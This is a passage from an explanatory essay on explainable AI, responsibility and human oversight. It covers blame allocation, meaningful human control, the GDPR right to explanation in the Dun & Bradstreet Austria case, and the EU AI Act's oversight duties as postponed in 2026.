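The argument about opacity depends on whether one asks how a system works in general or why it made a particular decision. Brożek and colleagues imagine an algorithm that helps judges to sentence repeat offenders. It might find that highly intelligent people without permanent jobs are more likely to reoffend, and recommend longer sentences for them. Brożek and colleagues admit that nobody would know whether it had used this pattern or another. A judge who knows only that the algorithm finds patterns therefore cannot tell whether it recommended a longer sentence because someone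 was unemployed. Herbert likewise needs to know why the system ranked April low, not how ranking systems work. If human minds are just as opaque, that may be a reason to check judges more carefully.

Unpredictability can also be dangerous, not just uncomfortable. A driver who does not expect her car to follow tar seams is in danger even if she feels calm. Brożek and colleagues conclude that explanations should be judged more by psychological criteria, such as understanding and trust, than by technical ones. If designers took this to mean that faithfulness mattered less, they could make a system seem less strange without making it any safer to supervise.

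### Blame without control

Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, fear that explanations may misplace responsibility, contrary to the assumption so far that they help to assign it correctly. When an algorithm gives reasons, people can see it as an agent that acted on them, and so blame it when its developers deserve the blame.

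Blame may also fall on the people whom the algorithm judges. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that she would have got a loan if she had offered more collateral. The message suggests that she could have changed the result, but she may have nothing more to offer. The developers choose which facts an explanation mentions, so they can also draw attention away from their own decisions.

Lima and colleagues support this with studies in which people blamed AI systems for harm, whether or not the systems gave explanations. In one study, people blamed an AI that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges. These studies don't show that adding an explanation increases the blame. That prediction is plausible, and an experiment could test it by giving only some people an explanation of a harmful decision.

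The person using the system is at risk too. Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Baum and colleagues come close to recommending such an arrangement when they say that a human in the loop provides an "easily detectable and plausible candidate" for responsibility. One of their examples is the self-driving Uber that killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. They call the safety driver the most salient candidate for responsibility, though not the only one. Their own premise about knowledge limits this argument, because being easy to identify does not make a person responsible.

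Explanations could nevertheless make it easier to blame someone unfairly. Suppose Herbert's company shows him a list of forty factors for each applicant and gives him thirty seconds to decide. If he approves a discriminatory rejection, the company can produce a record that the explanation was on his screen. By Baum and colleagues' standard, he was hardly in a position to know what he was doing, but he may struggle to prove it. An investigator would need to ask whether he received an explanation and whether he had the time, training and authority to act on it.

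Lima and colleagues recommend readable models over after-the-fact explanations because readable models draw attention to what the developers did. They also want developers to test explanations with the people who will use them and the people the decisions affect. Such tests could show whether an explanation gives people real control or only the impression of it.

### Tracking and tracing

Theories of meaningful human control try to say what real control would be. The phrase comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a person might formally approve attacks without having any real influence over them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed a general theory in 2018, which Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains and criticises. It has two conditions:

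- **Tracking:** the system responds to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation.
- **Tracing:** at least one person understands what the system can do and appreciates her own moral responsibility for its behaviour.

"System" here includes people and institutions as well as the machine. For a self-driving car, it includes the driver, the traffic laws and the roads. The car at the merge fails the tracking condition because it follows a line of tar instead of responding to the truck, the gap and the edge of the road. A perfect explanation would reveal this failure but not correct it. Tracing requires more than naming the safety driver as the responsible person. She also needs suitable training, and the car has to give her a real chance to act.

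Neither condition mentions explanations. Santoni de Sio thinks explainability is useful but neither necessary nor sufficient for closing responsibility gaps. Kozlovski thinks that when an AI advises a person, as in Herbert's case, access to the system's reasons will often be an effective way to achieve tracing. Baum and colleagues say that having a human in the loop who receives reasons may be one way to achieve meaningful human control, but they are less optimistic about control over fully autonomous systems.

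Explanations matter more to tracking than this suggests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system to respond to reasons "demonstrably and verifiably". Good results alone do not demonstrate that a car does this, because it can stay safe by coincidence. Demonstrating it requires a test like the engineer's erasures, which partly explains what the car did. The engineer can run such a test long before anyone is on the ramp, so the theory does not require the driver to get an explanation while driving.

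Kozlovski raises a problem that explanations cannot solve, which is that reasons sometimes fail to settle a choice. Someone deciding between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist may find that neither is better, but that they are not exactly equal either, since a slightly higher salary for lawyers would not decide the matter. Herbert could face the same difficulty in choosing between April and another applicant, Abigail. He and the system might agree on every fact and reason, and there might still be no uniquely correct answer. He would not learn this from a ranking that simply put Abigail first. A good explanation would show him that the reasons left the choice open, and he would then have to make it himself.

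## What does the law ask of explanation and oversight?

Under European Union law, an organisation may have to explain a decision to the person it affects, such as April, and may have a separate duty to enable a supervisor, such as Herbert, to control the system that helped to make it. April needs an explanation after the decision so that she can work out whether to challenge it and on what grounds, while Herbert needs to notice a bad ranking before he acts on it. Reasons that are enough for her appeal may not help him check the rankings of the next forty applicants.

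### A right to an explanation

The duty to people like April comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must still let April ask for a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

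Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears only in recital 71, part of the regulation's introductory text, which courts use to interpret the law but which creates no rights by itself. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman suggested in 2017 that the regulation might still effectively create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the regulation required only general information about how a system works. On their reading, a bank could tell every applicant that it considers income and past debts without ever explaining why it refused a particular person. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that a right to explanation would help much even if it existed, warning that it might be "something that fobs off data subjects with a remedy of little practical use".

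The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the main question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. CK complained, and the Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment. The firm objected that the logic was a trade secret. It had given CK a score and told her that certain social and demographic facts about her had equal weight. In 2019 an Austrian court found this insufficient. The City of Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling because it thought the firm had done enough, so CK went to court again.

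The second court saw signs of a more serious problem, that the explanation was unfaithful. The information the firm had given CK showed that her credit was very good, yet the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation may therefore have described a different result from the one that lost her the contract.

The Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The firm must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, briefly and in plain language, however complex the system is. Handing over an algorithm or describing every step of the calculation does not satisfy the duty, because she could not easily understand either. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the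 result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation Wachter and colleagues had proposed for loan refusals.

Because of the word "actually", the law requires explanations to be faithful. But a true counterfactual can leave out a factor that mattered, as some of Wachter and colleagues' counterfactuals left out race. A court-appointed expert listed address and sex among the data that might have gone into CK's score, so the firm could truthfully mention her address without mentioning her sex.

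CK would also find it hard to check what the firm told her, since she cannot run its software. The expert wanted her to have the formula, the value it gave to each fact about her, and a list of scores that the same calculation produced in the six months before and after hers. The Court did not require this. If a firm believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule that generally put trade secrets ahead of the right of access was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. A judge who has the formula can at least compare it with the firm's explanation, which CK could not do alone.

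### When a person makes the final decision

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it may not help April, whom Herbert rejected after seeing a ranking. A company might try to avoid the rule by having someone approve whatever the system proposes. European data protection authorities say that such token involvement does not count, but April would have to show that Herbert's was token.

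The Court of Justice narrowed this gap in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. CK could therefore rely on the rules against Dun & Bradstreet, even though the phone company had refused her.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* goes further, because it also covers decisions that people make with an AI's help. It applies to most of the uses that the Act's Annex III lists as "high-risk", including hiring, education and policing. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

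April might learn from this that Herbert consulted a ranking and rejected her mainly for lack of experience. The wording does not clearly entitle her to know why the system ranked her low, although the discrimination occurred in the ranking.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires a lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons, or tell her that she may ask for them, however much of the decision was automated. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. The rule fits Robbins's view that the need for an explanation depends on the decision and its possible harm. *Lost in Translation* (Wasserman Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren, 2023) says that such duties in credit, housing and employment have encouraged Americans to see an explanation as a precondition for challenging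 a decision.

A lender with a black-box model still has to find out the main reasons for a decision. If it uses feature attribution, the answer may depend on which method it chooses, since Krishna and colleagues found that common methods often rank the same features differently. Two lenders with identical models could send the same applicant different letters, one citing her income and the other her length of employment, and she might spend a year working on the wrong problem.

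### What a supervisor must be able to do

Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act set out the duty to supervisors. Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must cover matters such as the system's accuracy, limitations and arrangements for human oversight.

Article 14 says that people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the maker must enable supervisors, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

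- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour;
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly, taking into account the tools available for this;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

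The article does not require an explanation of each output. A maker could provide a saliency map, a disagreement alarm, a training course or a combination.

The law's most specific safeguard applies to systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The second check adds little if both people compare the same blurred photograph and make the same mistake.

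The provision on automation bias is unusual because it writes a psychological finding into law. But it requires only that supervisors be aware of the bias, and the deferral messages in Jabbour and colleagues' study seem to have influenced even clinicians who understood them. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, question whether the Act should regulate the risk of bias directly instead of only requiring awareness.

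Article 14 also sets no test for whether oversight is effective. Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding standards: people can take over when the system fails, they can catch its errors, or they and the system do better together than either would alone. A hospital with trained staff and a stop button might meet the lowest standard and still miss most of the system's wrong diagnoses, because nobody has a reason to press the button.

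The safety driver on the ramp cannot rely on Article 14. The Act leaves cars to the EU's separate vehicle safety laws, and lawmakers only have to take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

### What applies in December 2026

The duties to supervisors were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The EU published the regulation nine days before that date. The stated reasons include delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

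| Provision | Who benefits | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The person affected | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | Not postponed, but its effect is uncertain |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for uses such as hiring | Organisations and their supervisors | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14, for products such as medical devices | Organisations and their supervisors | Applies from 2 August 2028 |

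The Omnibus changed who has to follow Articles 13, 14 and 86 and when, but not their wording. The new rules will not cover a hiring system that is on the market before December 2027 until its design changes significantly, and the maker can go on selling identical copies. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply. For some products, the Commission can limit the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 if other product laws offer at least equal protection.

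Another amendment affects supervisors' training. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI well enough. Now they only have to support staff in developing that understanding, and need not guarantee any particular level.

It is unclear whether April could use Article 86 today. An online copy of *Article 86* from before the Omnibus gives its starting date as 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus did not change that date. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* does not mention Article 86. April would have to persuade a court that a system can be high-risk before the classification rules apply, and even then the exemption for existing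 systems might defeat her claim.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world and finds that they assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. But the research it reviews suggests that people can't, because they often follow an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice, and explanations do not reliably help. This agrees with the experiments on overreliance.

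If people cannot oversee an AI system effectively, a rule requiring them to do so may do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS risk scores when sentencing, provided that the scores came with written warnings and did not determine the sentence. The judges' discretion thus helped to justify using a secret formula that they could not examine. Green adds that agencies and software companies can blame the human overseer when something goes wrong. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the researcher Johannes Walter similarly complains that many people treat oversight as a panacea and stop worrying about an AI once a human is watching it.

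Green would rely on "institutional oversight" instead. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review the justification, and the agency could not go ahead without democratic approval.

The demand for evidence would fill the main gap in Article 14. Suppose an agency hides 50 known errors among 1,000 test cases and its reviewers catch 20. The agency would know that its reviewers miss 60% of the errors, and could decide whether the system was still worth using. It would also have to count how many correct outputs the reviewers overturned. Public approval is harder to extend beyond government, because people don't expect to vote on the software a private company uses to hire managers.

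Green's criticism applies less fully to the AI Act than to a policy that relies on oversight alone, because oversight under Article 14 is a safeguard especially for risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and data quality. But this safeguard still depends on a supervisor being able to deal with the remaining risks, which may come from the errors that are hardest to see.

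### Reasons, records and appeals

Explanations to the people affected face a similar objection. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) starts from four purposes that giving reasons serves in law: to improve decisions, to help people challenge them, to respect the people involved as autonomous agents, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority.

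A judge who has to write down her reasons is likely to think more carefully, because colleagues and higher courts may read them, but a credit model makes the same prediction whether or not anyone will ask for an explanation. Automatically generated text also probably does not show the respect that people show each other by giving reasons. Nor does it necessarily help someone challenge a decision. A legal reason usually appeals to a rule broader than the case, whereas "Your address lowered your score by 12 points" gives a cause without explaining why an address should count.

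That leaves authority, which Wasserman Rozen and colleagues think technical explanations strengthen too well. An explanation can persuade people to accept a decision without making it any better or fairer. They conclude that a right to explanation could sometimes do more harm than good, and urge regulators to reconsider it.

Their argument about careful decisions is strongest when no person is involved. Herbert can feel the pressure of having to explain himself, and so can the people who choose the credit model. If a bank's managers know they will have to tell thousands of applicants that their address counted against them, they may leave addresses out. The pressure then has an effect before the model makes any decision, but only if the explanations are faithful enough to mention the address.

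The defence is also stronger on appeals than the objection suggests. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues themselves note that reasons leave a record for later review, help people prepare a case and help them decide whether to appeal. Knowing what caused a decision can be enough for this, even if the bank never justifies the rule it applied. If the score depended on an address where the applicant no longer lives, she can correct it, and if it depended on her sex, she may have a claim for discrimination.

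CK's case shows how such a record can work. Because Dun & Bradstreet had to give her some account, a court could compare it with the refusal and see that the two conflicted. But more than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, which left the decision in her case to the court in Vienna. Few people would go to that trouble over a phone contract, so most unfaithful explanations will go unchallenged unless regulators test them without waiting for a complaint.
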